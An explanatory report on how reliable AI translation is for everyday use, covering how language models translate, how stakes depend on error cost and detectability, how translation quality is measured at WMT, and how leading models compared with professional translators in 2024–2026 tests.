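# How reliable AI translation is for everyday use, and where human translators are still better

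## What AI translation is used for, and what makes a use low-stakes

In machine translation (MT), software rather than a person translates a source text into a target text. For decades, companies and public bodies used MT mainly for first drafts, which professionals then corrected. Today most users rely on the uncorrected output, whether they are pointing a phone at a menu or trying to speak with a patient who shares no language with them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce a growing share of these translations.

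More than a billion people use Google to translate about a trillion words each month, or roughly a thousand words per person, according to Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. The phrase people translate most often is "thank you", with "how are you?" and "I love you" also near the top. About a third of mobile app users are learning or practising a language. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite a 2021 estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators.

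People now use chatbots for translation as well as dedicated apps. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users, for all purposes, at more than a billion. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English stands out among personal uses in Pakistan. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults and found that 94% had used machine translation and 80% had used a chatbot. The true shares are probably lower, because the respondents were volunteers and 69% had a degree, compared with about 15% of Italians.

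People also use machine translation at work. Carpuat and colleagues report a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom, 33% of whom had used it in their work. Most of these users worked in health and social care, and some worked in legal, emergency and police services. Few had any training in machine translation, and many relied on their own phones and free public tools.

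### How a language model translates

A large language model is a program that developers have trained, on enormous amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Translation is a special case of that prediction. The software first cuts the request (say, "Translate into English", followed by a Spanish sentence) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The loop stops when the pick is a special end marker. In symbols, with t1, t2, t3 for the successive tokens of the target text:

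P(target text given source text) = P(t1 given source) × P(t2 given source, t1) × P(t3 given source, t1, t2) × …

The model uses context to choose between possible meanings. The Spanish *banco* can mean a bank or a bench. If the sentence also contains *parque*, a park, "bench" becomes more likely, while a mention of money three paragraphs earlier would make "bank" more likely. Each choice also affects the later ones, so if the model wrongly chooses "bank", the rest of the sentence will tend to fit that meaning. This typical kind of failure can produce good English with the wrong meaning, which translators would call fluent but not accurate. The basic process doesn't include comparing the finished translation with the original, but developers can add that step. Carpuat and colleagues describe workflows in which a model drafts a translation, evaluates the draft and then revises it.

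Earlier systems could only translate. The first version of Google's translator, in 2006, relied on statistics about how often words and short phrases occur. Google moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses its Gemini language models. In a typical neural system of the 2016 generation, an encoder turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder uses them to produce the target text one token at a time, as language models do.

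Developers typically train dedicated translation systems on parallel texts, which are sentences paired with their translations, for a fixed set of language pairs. A large language model learns to translate almost by accident, from the multilingual text in its general training data. Stap (2025) reports in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* that this broader training also lets models handle whole documents, adjust formality, translate idioms by meaning and adapt to a specialised field from a few examples. When Stap trained models further on parallel texts, general translation quality rose but most of these extra abilities declined, starting at as few as 18,000 examples. Mixing in ordinary text in a single language preserved more of them.

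Dedicated translation systems have kept an advantage over language models on language pairs with little training text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison on more than 100 languages in which eight language models did worse than dedicated multilingual systems on these pairs. Which kind is better now depends on the language. In the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) of the European Association for Machine Translation, Moerman, Tezcan and Macken tested both kinds on material from asylum reception. The dedicated system was better overall, but Google's Gemini Pro beat it in 6 of 14 languages. The two kinds are also merging. *Omnilingual MT* describes an encoder-decoder translator built from a language model. Users can no longer tell which kind of system an app uses by looking at it.

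### Three purposes

People translate to understand something for themselves, to talk with someone, or to give others a text they will rely on. Carpuat and colleagues take this division from a 2002 framework, in which the three uses are called assimilation, communication and dissemination. Someone skimming foreign news needs the gist and can tolerate clumsy sentences. In a chat, the next reply can reveal a misunderstanding. A public announcement has to be right when it goes out, because its readers cannot ask what it meant. An application form or a witness statement is in the same category, because an office will act on the words as written.

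The purpose of a translation also determines which language the user doesn't know, as Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translation in the Hands of Many*. Someone reading a foreign website doesn't know the source language, so they can notice an odd sentence but not a fluent one that is mistranslated. Someone writing to a foreign landlord doesn't know the target language and can't even tell whether the message is fluent. The landlord may not know that software translated the message, and would then take a rude or baffling sentence to be the sender's own.

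### What translators and interpreters do

Professional translators work with written text and interpreters with speech. Producing equivalent sentences is only part of either job. Before starting, a translator asks for a brief covering what the translation is for, where it will appear and who will read it, including the readers' variety of the language and level of education. Many translators specialise in a field such as law or medicine, and know its terms or look them up. Translators can also repair a sentence garbled by bad punctuation or a wrong homophone, by working out what the writer meant or asking them.

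Asking matters because languages differ in what a writer has to specify. The English phrase "a doctor and a nurse" doesn't indicate either person's sex, but an Italian translation usually has to. Respondents in the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues complained that chatbots consistently returned *un medico e un'infermiera*, a male doctor and a female nurse. A human translator can find out who the two people are. Software can accept this information too, and Google's app now has a button for adding context, but the user has to realise that context is missing.

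Interpreters working live can ask a speaker to repeat an unclear phrase, and they convey tone as well as content. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpretation in health care (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026), lists emotional tone and cultural meaning among the things current AI systems often miss. The review also points to a gap in accountability. A professional interpreter is responsible for their work, but when a hospital's translation app makes a mistake, it is unclear whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator is responsible.

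In post-editing, software drafts a translation and a human translator corrects it against the source. This is standard practice in the translation industry, and it provides a working definition of good enough. One study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* counts a translation as publishable if it has no major or critical errors, meaning none that would make it unfit for release without post-editing. But checking a translation properly requires reading both languages, and most people use machine translation because they can't. Carpuat and colleagues cite evidence that people who read only the target language can still correct some output if they know the subject or have alternative translations to choose from. Users who can't read the target language can only decide whether to send the translation.

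### Stakes as expected harm

How much any of this matters depends on four things: how likely an error is, how likely it is to slip past the people involved, what it costs if it does, and whether they can undo the damage. A use is low-stakes if a wrong translation costs little and the user will probably notice it and can put it right. The first three factors multiply:

expected harm per use = P(error) × P(unnoticed given error) × cost

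The harm from a translation error is the loss that remains after people have corrected what they can, so it already reflects how reversible the error is. A traveller sent to the wrong platform loses the half hour until the next train. Someone who signs a contract they misunderstood may lose the full amount.

The figures below are illustrative; none of them is a measurement.

| Use | P(error) | P(unnoticed given error) | Cost | Expected harm |
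|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, diner who eats anything | 0.10 | 0.5 | $10 | $0.50 |
| Dosage instruction, patient at home | 0.01 | 0.8 | $10,000 | $80 |
| Same menu, diner with a peanut allergy | 0.005 | 0.9 | $10,000 | $45 |

The menu translation has ten times as many errors as the dosage instruction but does 1/160 of the harm. The dosage instruction's error rate would have to fall to one in 16,000 for it to be as harmless as the menu. Human checking can also reduce the harm. If a pharmacist goes over the instruction with the patient and catches nine errors in ten, the expected harm drops from $80 to $10 with the same software. Developers would have to cut the error rate to an eighth of its current level to achieve the same reduction through accuracy alone.

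The third row is the reason to attach stakes to a use and not to a type of text. The menu is the same and so is the translation. For the allergic diner only one kind of error counts, the kind that loses the peanuts, and the table makes it rare, at one dish in 200. But a dish without the word "peanut" looks entirely normal, and the cost of missing it is a medical emergency instead of a disappointing dinner. Expected harm is 90 times what it was for the diner at the next table. (The labels on packaged food and medicine raise the same problem.)

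Sorting by type of text is still useful as a first pass. For hospitals, Kokorelias and colleagues propose rating scheduling notices as low-risk and allowing AI translation with basic checks. They rate routine discharge instructions as moderate-risk, so a clinician or other staff member should verify the translation. They rate consent discussions and complex diagnoses as high-risk and require a professional interpreter. Their reasoning fits the formula fairly well, because staff can review and correct a written instruction before the patient goes home, while a live conversation leaves no time for that. But the categories will be wrong for some individual cases. A wrong date in a scheduling notice is a nuisance for a routine check-up but could be serious for someone waiting to start cancer treatment.

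The multiplication also treats the chance of noticing as the same for all errors, when some, such as gibberish, are much easier to spot than others, such as a dropped "not". A stricter calculation would work out the product for each kind of error and add up the results. Lay users' instincts are a poor guide here, since *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that fluency errors affect people's trust in MT more than errors of meaning do. Circumstances also affect the result. Readers have less reason to suspect an error if a website does not disclose that it uses MT, and a notice that stays up for a year can mislead someone every day.

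Whether a translation's expected harm is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Kokorelias and colleagues note that interpreters are often unavailable because of cost, delays and staff shortages, and that patients who do not speak the local language already face misdiagnosis and wrong treatment. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a patient who cannot read the dosage instruction has a one-in-ten chance of the same $10,000 accident. The expected cost is then $1,000 without a translation, compared with $80 with machine translation. If the hospital could instead get a professional translation with a tenth as many errors, each just as hard to notice, the expected cost would be $8.

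## How translation quality is measured, and why the measures disagree

The error rates in the previous section's table were illustrative. Measuring real ones requires comparing translations with their source texts and recording the errors. Much of the published evidence comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups and companies run their systems on the same new texts. Paid annotators or computer programs then score each sentence or short passage of the output. The scoring methods often disagree, and the choice of method can determine whether a human translator scores higher than the machines.

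### MQM

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator who knows both languages highlights each error in a translation and gives it a type (mistranslation, omission, grammar, punctuation and so on) and a severity. A formula turns these marks into a score. With the usual weights, which Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, also apply, it is:

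MQM score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

A lower MQM score is better. The list of errors shows developers whether a system drops sentences or just misplaces commas, but it takes time and expertise to produce. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the error types. The core version of MQM has 8 categories and 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200. Some, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", overlap so much that annotators have to choose between them arbitrarily.

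The weights are a bigger problem for people who rely on a translation. Suppose two systems translate a medicine leaflet. One produces five awkward phrasings, all minor errors, and scores 5 × 1 = 5. The other reads smoothly but changes 5 mg to 50 mg, a single major error that also scores 5. With one more awkward phrase, the harmless translation would score worse than the dangerous one, 6 to 5. Some versions of MQM have a "critical" severity above major, but the usual formula gives it no weight of its own.

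### ESA

Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out the error types. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, then chooses a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that at WMT in 2025, 0 meant broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in that task and MQM for the other two. Marking errors mainly makes the annotator read closely before scoring, and no formula connects the marks to the score. An annotator can therefore give the wrong dose a 10 and the five awkward phrasings an 80, but the method doesn't ensure this.

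ESA is also quicker than MQM. Popov and colleagues cite median times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, and argue that both are too short to catch subtle errors. To test this, they had 13 professional translators re-annotate English-to-Russian translations from WMT24, seven by machines and one human reference (a professional's translation used as a benchmark). The translators used a new protocol called RATE, which has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and found 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's annotators.

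Most of that sevenfold difference probably comes from the annotators and the time they took. A separate group of in-house evaluators, with good English but no required translation experience, used ordinary ESA and found 3.34 errors per segment. No annotator used both protocols, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the people from that of the method. The professionals found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators found only 21% of the errors the professionals had marked. This suggests that quick annotation misses many errors and that its error rates could be several times too low, although the professionals may also have been fussier.

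### Contrastive ESA

In standard ESA, annotators see one translation at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing them several translations of the same document side by side. Annotators mark the errors in each translation and score it in steps of five points, using more detailed descriptions of what the scores mean. A score of 85 or more requires the translation to convey the full meaning and read naturally, and a score of 20 or less means the text is unusable without retranslation. WMT adopted the method in 2026, showing three translations at a time.

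Their main experiment covered English to Japanese, with 97 segments from news articles, narrated videos and screenshots of social media posts. There were ten translations of each, nine by machines and one by a professional. The annotators, who were professional translators, saw them either singly or in groups of two, three or four. These are the average scores for the human translation and the five strongest systems, seen singly and in groups of three:

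| Translation | One at a time | Three at a time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 | 2.8 |
| Algharb (a WMT25 entry) | 80.1 | 82.6 | 2.5 |
| Human | 75.5 | 81.3 | 5.8 |
| Command A | 76.5 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 4.6 |

The human translation's rank changed with the number of translations rated together, even though the translations stayed the same. Rated on its own, it came fifth, 4.9 points behind Gemini. In groups of three, it passed Command A and Claude 4 to come third, 1.9 points behind Gemini. It tied with Claude 4 for fourth in pairs and came third again in groups of four.

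Some of this movement is noise. Two annotators scoring the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they saw it alone and by 17 when they saw it among three. If those differences are random, and each average covers 97 segments scored twice, the gap between two averages has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. The human translation's deficits of 1.0 points against Command A and 0.6 against Claude 4 were therefore already too small to mean much. The 4.9-point gap to Gemini when translations were shown singly is harder to attribute to chance, but the 1.9-point gap when three were shown together could be chance. A study that used only the first method would have reported a clear win for Gemini, while one that used only the second would have reported a near tie.

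It isn't clear why the human translation gained so much. Perhaps professionals restructure sentences more freely, which can look like an error until the annotator sees that other translators also had to depart from the original. The experiment did not test this, and the weakest system, Laniqo, gained even more (6.5 points, against 5.8 for the human translation and 2.8 for Gemini). Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment when they judged translations in groups of three (1.5) than when they judged them singly (1.9). They may have recognised more legitimate choices, or they may have read less closely.

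The side-by-side method is also faster. With three translations on screen, annotators needed 54 seconds per segment instead of 78. A translation scores slightly lower, by about half a point, when it appears next to a stronger one, but grouping translations at random evens this out.

### Whether machines have overtaken people

The Russian data show the same dependence on method. Popov and colleagues ranked the eight translations using three sets of annotations, and calculated both a 0–100 score and an MQM score from each. The human reference finished in these places:

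| Annotators and protocol | Rank by 0–100 score | Rank by MQM formula |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators, ESA | 3rd | 1st |
| In-house evaluators, ESA | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional translators, RATE | 1st | 3rd |

The professionals' judgments were easier to interpret when accuracy and fluency were scored separately. The human reference was the most fluent of the eight translations, scoring 87.1 compared with 84.1 for the best machine, Dubformer. On accuracy it scored 80.8, behind Dubformer at 83.7 and Claude 3.5 at 82.4 but ahead of the other five machines. This is roughly the reverse of the common view that software writes smoothly but gets the meaning wrong. Any single score has to weigh accuracy against fluency, so which translation ranks first here depends on the weight given to each.

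Anyone claiming that machines have overtaken human translators should therefore specify who judged, how long they took, what they saw on the screen, and whether they were scoring meaning or style. It also matters which human the machines beat, because a human reference is usually one translator's version, and beating it doesn't show that machines are better than translators in general. In both studies, the best systems were so close to a professional on general text that the test design could change which ranked higher. Both studies tested systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have moved clearly ahead.

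### Learned metrics

Human annotation is too slow and expensive for everyday development, so developers use automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Older metrics compare a translation's wording with that of a human reference translation. One of them, chrF, counts the short character sequences the two share, so it gives a lower score to a correct translation that uses different words.

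Learned metrics are designed to compare meaning rather than wording. COMET-22 takes the source, the translation and a human reference, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates a quality score from them. Its developers trained it on human scores of earlier translations, mostly from WMT between 2017 and 2019. MetricX-25 works on the same principle but is built on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and its training data include MQM scores as well as simpler ratings from 2015 to 2023. Both produce a single number, which doesn't show what is wrong with a translation or whether it matters. A related metric, xCOMET, also marks the likely errors.

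Developers can also optimise for a metric, deliberately or not. A common technique is to generate many candidate translations and keep the one that scores best. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that do this. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated their results without systems that optimise for metrics, COMET-22's agreement with people on the ranking of systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while chrF's hardly changed.

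Comparing metric scores across languages is also risky. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that equally good translations can score differently depending on the language, so a system's average over 30 languages may partly reflect which languages are in the set. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that metrics are less accurate for the best systems, which are the ones people most want to compare.

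### AI models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also grade translations. The developer gives it the source text, the translation and instructions much like those for human annotators, and it returns a score, a list of errors or both. It needs no special training and usually no human translation for comparison.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes an AI judge, FACET, that checks accuracy, fluency and consistency in three separate requests to the same model. For accuracy, the model receives the source and the translation. For fluency, it receives only the translation, so that differences in meaning can't affect its judgment. For consistency, it receives the whole translated document and checks that names and terms stay the same throughout. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and a segment's score is the sum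 of its severities with a minus sign. The consistency check changed about a tenth of the scores but didn't change how the translation systems ranked, partly because the model had trouble keeping track of names and terms over long texts.

FACET's rankings give reason for caution about using AI judges to compare people with machines. Two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, had both a human translation made from scratch and one made by post-editing. In both pairs, FACET ranked the post-edited version first and the from-scratch version fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that post-editing may produce more polished text, or that an AI judge may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the source and penalise freer human choices. They had no human scores for the same texts, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

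AI judges can also miss an error that any native speaker would notice. In data from WMT25, about 60% of translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Human annotators gave these translations zero, as instructed. Almaghout and colleagues gave four AI judges the same instruction, but the judges scored the translations highly because the meaning was correct.

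### Quality estimation

Quality estimation methods, such as FACET, score a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a human reference translation. Quality estimation is the only automatic option for most everyday translation, because users rarely have a professional translation to compare against. It can also run on modest hardware. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of MQM errors and a corrected translation in one pass. An organisation can run such models itself and keep confidential documents in-house. The models' rankings of translation systems agreed with human rankings better than those of traditional learned metrics did.

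Older quality estimation programs are much weaker. Lavie and colleagues compared COMETKiwi-22, the reference-free relative of COMET-22, with a program deliberately given only the translation, not the source, so it could not check whether the meaning was right. That program still agreed with human scores slightly better than COMETKiwi-22 did, both in ranking systems (0.57 compared with 0.53) and on individual segments (0.49 compared with 0.48). Access to the source seems to have given COMETKiwi-22 no benefit on those texts.

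### How well automatic scores agree with people

WMT26 compared automatic scores with human ones in two ways. At the segment level, the measure takes two translations that annotators saw on the same screen and asks whether the program put a similar distance between them. It is a correlation, so 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. At the system level, the measure asks whether the program's scores and the human scores lead to the same conclusion about which of two systems is better, and with similar certainty. For scale, a program that saw only the source text, and so knew nothing about any translation, scored 0.51 on the system-level measure in 2025. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduce these WMT26 results for eight translation directions:

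| Program | Uses a reference? | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (AI judge) | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (AI judge) | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

AI judges now lead both at ranking systems and at judging individual segments. A year earlier they led only at ranking systems, and GPT-4.1 did worse than chrF on individual segments. AI judges are good enough to help a developer choose between two systems, but they are less useful to someone checking a single translation, because a correlation of 0.736 accounts for only about 54% (0.736 squared) of the variation in annotators' preferences.

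People don't agree very well with each other either. Almaghout and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement among human annotators was below that for nearly all language pairs and types of text, as was agreement between AI judges and humans. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be unrealistic for a task this subjective. Agreement was lowest for detailed MQM annotation and for low-resource languages such as Maasai, which have little text available for training translation systems.

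Annotators disagreed even about which segments had no errors. Almaghout and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' lists of error-free segments with F1, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The score was 0.47 for ESA and 0.10 for MQM. Annotators often disagree about whether a choice is a minor error or acceptable, and a longer passage gives them more chances to differ.

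*Hy-MT3* reports a similar spread in scores. Ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100 on average. When they compared two translations of the same text, they preferred the same one as a panel of experts only 54.7% of the time on average, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores.

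Averaging scores over many segments cancels out random disagreement between annotators, so the ranking of systems can be fairly stable even when the scores of individual segments are not. But averaging can't remove a tendency that annotators share, such as missing errors because they read too fast. Programs trained on those annotators' scores are likely to pick up the same tendency.

### Average quality and critical errors

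All these methods usually produce an average score, which can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 sentences of medical instructions. The first scores 98 on 990 sentences and zero on the other ten, which contain wrong doses, so its average is about 97. The second is slightly stiff throughout but makes no dangerous errors, and it scores 95 on every sentence. The first system's average is two points higher despite the wrong doses. A system can therefore improve in average quality while making more critical errors (mistranslations that could lead to a harmful act or a serious loss), or the reverse.

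Length matters as well, because people use whole documents. If each sentence has probability p of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that a document of n sentences has no errors is p to the power n. For a 20-sentence leaflet and a system that gets 97% of sentences right:

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

Only about 54% of leaflets would be free of errors. For that share to reach 95%, the system could make at most one error in about 390 sentences.

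Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they tend to cluster. A system that misunderstands a term may get it wrong every time the term appears. With the same 97% sentence accuracy, the share of leaflets without errors could be as high as 97%, if all the errors fell in a few leaflets where every sentence was wrong, or as low as 40%, if no leaflet had more than one. A hospital therefore can't work out from sentence accuracy alone how many of its leaflets contain a mistake, or how many of the mistakes are dangerous. If one error in 30 is critical, about 2% of the leaflets contain a critical error.

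Some tests come closer to measuring these rates. In 2026 WMT added a task in which programs identify error-free segments, defined as those that human annotators scored at least 85 and marked with no errors (WMT26, 2026). This is stricter than looking for critical errors, since one clumsy phrase is enough to fail a segment. The publishability standard from the previous section, which rules out major and critical errors, is closer to what most users need.

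Plain accuracy would be a poor way to grade such programs. If only 100 segments in 1,000 are error-free, a program that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but useless. WMT26 therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which scores that program 0 and a perfect program 1. Suppose another program approves 100 of the 1,000 segments, and 60 of those are error-free. It is right on 92% of segments, but its coefficient is only 0.56, and 40% of the translations it approves contain errors.

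The result also depends on the cut-off a program uses to turn a score into a yes or no. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, get the score from a language model. They had only standard ESA data for tuning the cut-off, while WMT26 used contrastive ESA, so they chose a setup that would still work reasonably well if the best cut-off moved. The Japanese experiment suggests this concern was justified, since Gemini's average rose from 80.4 to 85.4, past WMT26's threshold of 85, when annotators saw one other translation next to it. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they had to build practice data by randomly damaging 1,000 segments and assuming that another 1,000 were fine.

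Critical error detection looks for translation errors that change the meaning. *How Small Can You Go?* tests how well models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on personal devices, do this for English-to-German translations. It reports results separately for translations with and without critical errors, so good results on the many translations without them can't hide a model's failure to detect the errors.

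Developers can also count the translations that contain a given kind of error. In *Hy-MT3*, an AI judge checked 5,000 real-world translations by Tencent's previous model, Hy-MT2, and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them and omissions or additions in 21%. The same model's average scores on a standard benchmark covering 33 languages were between 88 and 92 out of 100. The texts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but few people who saw only the averages would guess that so many of the real-world translations had accuracy problems.

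Measuring the rate of rare errors also requires a much larger test than measuring average quality. If annotators check n sentences and find no critical errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a system makes fewer than one critical error per 1,000 sentences therefore takes about 3,000 sentences with no critical errors, checked by people who would have noticed one. Finding none in 97 segments, the number in the Japanese experiment, would be compatible with a critical error in one of every 33 segments.

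## How large models compare with human translators on general text

WMT's general task is the largest regular comparison of machine translation with professional translators' work. In 2024, the human translation finished in the winning group in 7 of 11 language pairs, although the best machine output from English to Spanish was already close to flawless (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, the human translation won or shared the win in only 6 of 15 pairs. In 2026, human translations made from scratch scored highest overall, but they covered only a few languages.

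### The 2025 test

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems. Research groups and companies entered 36, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly general-purpose language models. Annotators scored 16 language pairs: English into 13 languages, Czech into German and Ukrainian, and Japanese into Chinese. No pair had English as the target language, so the results don't cover translating a foreign website into English.

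The English texts were mainly newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, automatic transcripts of 30- to 50-second YouTube clips, and fiction, with about 9,000 words of each. The Czech texts also included school exercises.

Systems had become too good for the older tests, so the WMT25 organisers looked for harder texts. They collected more news, speech and social media than they needed, then ran a program that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality and removed garbled ones by hand. Annotators then scored only the half of the test on which the systems' translations differed most. Systems should therefore usually translate everyday text better than the WMT25 scores suggest.

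The organisers ranked the systems by average score and tested whether each difference was statistically significant. Systems whose scores didn't differ significantly share a range of ranks, and systems with overlapping ranges form a cluster. The human translation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT were all in the top cluster for English to Korean, so their order within it means little.

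### People and machines in 2025

Among the machine systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first or tied for first in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Fifteen of the pairs also had a human translation, and Gemini ranked above it in eight, level with it in two and below it in five. The table compares the human translation with the best machine system in the 13 pairs where annotators gave scores from 0 to 100. The best system was Gemini in all of these except Chinese (Algharb) and Egyptian Arabic (GPT-4.1).

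| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
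| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |

The other two pairs used MQM. The human translation won outright from Japanese to Chinese and shared the win in Korean.

Small models can do well on this test. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters and can run on a good desktop computer, scored higher than the human translation in seven of the 13 language pairs in the table. Machine translation is also far cheaper. Gemini translated the whole test, roughly a million words of source text across all languages, for $251. At an illustrative rate of ten cents a word, an agency would charge about $100,000.

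For most segments, at least one system produced an excellent translation (a score of 90 or more), but even the best system for a language often scored lower.

### How good the human translations were

A single agency produced each human translation, and a different sponsor paid for each language pair. Kocmi and colleagues warn that quality may vary between languages as a result. They add that the translations may contain errors and may not have had the revision that a sworn translation or a published book would get.

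The Russian result looks like a case of this. Two AI judges gave the Russian translation the lowest average score of the 13 human translations they checked, and annotators ranked it around tenth. The 12.9-point gap probably reflects a weak human translation as well as a strong machine translation. When Popov and colleagues re-annotated the 2024 Russian data (see the previous section), the human translation was close to the best machine translations.

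The annotators varied too. Those for Icelandic were paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience, while those for Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai were bilingual workers from a paid online platform. A single annotator scored all the Czech-to-German translations. The two who scored English-to-Ukrainian translations spent 23 seconds on an average segment, or 0.3 seconds per source word, which is about ordinary reading speed for one text, though they had two to compare.

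The organisers also chose text types that annotators could judge without subject expertise, so the test can't show whether a cardiologist would accept a translated discharge letter. An annotator without medical training could easily pass a fluent sentence that named the wrong drug class.

The Serbian results can change considerably depending on who annotates the errors. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator rescored 40 documents in nine versions. The official annotators had missed some non-existent words and marked some correct passages as errors. They had flagged 19.2% of the words in the human translation, while the researcher flagged 7.8%. Gemini stayed ahead after the rescoring, but its lead shrank from 2.5 points to half a point.

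The researcher also marked passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's and 1% or less in those by GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. GemTrans, a system that ranked in the middle, had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. Such passages don't improve a translation's score under an annotation method that counts only errors.

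### Speech and fiction

Speech was the hardest text type in 2025 and fiction the easiest. For English to Estonian, the best entry, human or machine, scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of speech mainly to errors in the automatic transcripts, which carry over into the translations. Systems could use the original audio but didn't have to. The people who translated the Czech clips first corrected the transcripts while watching the videos, so they started from a better text.

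The fiction result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers hadn't selected for difficulty. Error marking also tends to miss style, which a later section discusses.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 test used harder texts and a new scoring method. Annotators compared translations side by side, and each document came with instructions that counted towards the score. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes a human evaluation of one system on both the 2024 and the 2026 test. For languages with plenty of training text, the 2024 test was nearly solved and the 2026 test was much harder. Some of the annotators were different, but the gap in difficulty is a good reason not to read scores from different years as a trend.

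According to WMT26, its references for automatic metrics were machine translations that people had post-edited or programs had selected, and none were human translations made from scratch. However, the organisers entered human work in the competition as if it came from another system. The rankings by Kim and colleagues include human translations made from scratch in 7 of 21 language pairs and post-edited machine translations in 6.

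*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the results for 16 language pairs from the organisers' released annotations. Human translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Post-edited translation came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. The order changes because each spoken clip is a document with one segment, while a software document can have 37. In the data for the team's own entry, speech makes up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents, so counting documents equally gives speech far more weight.

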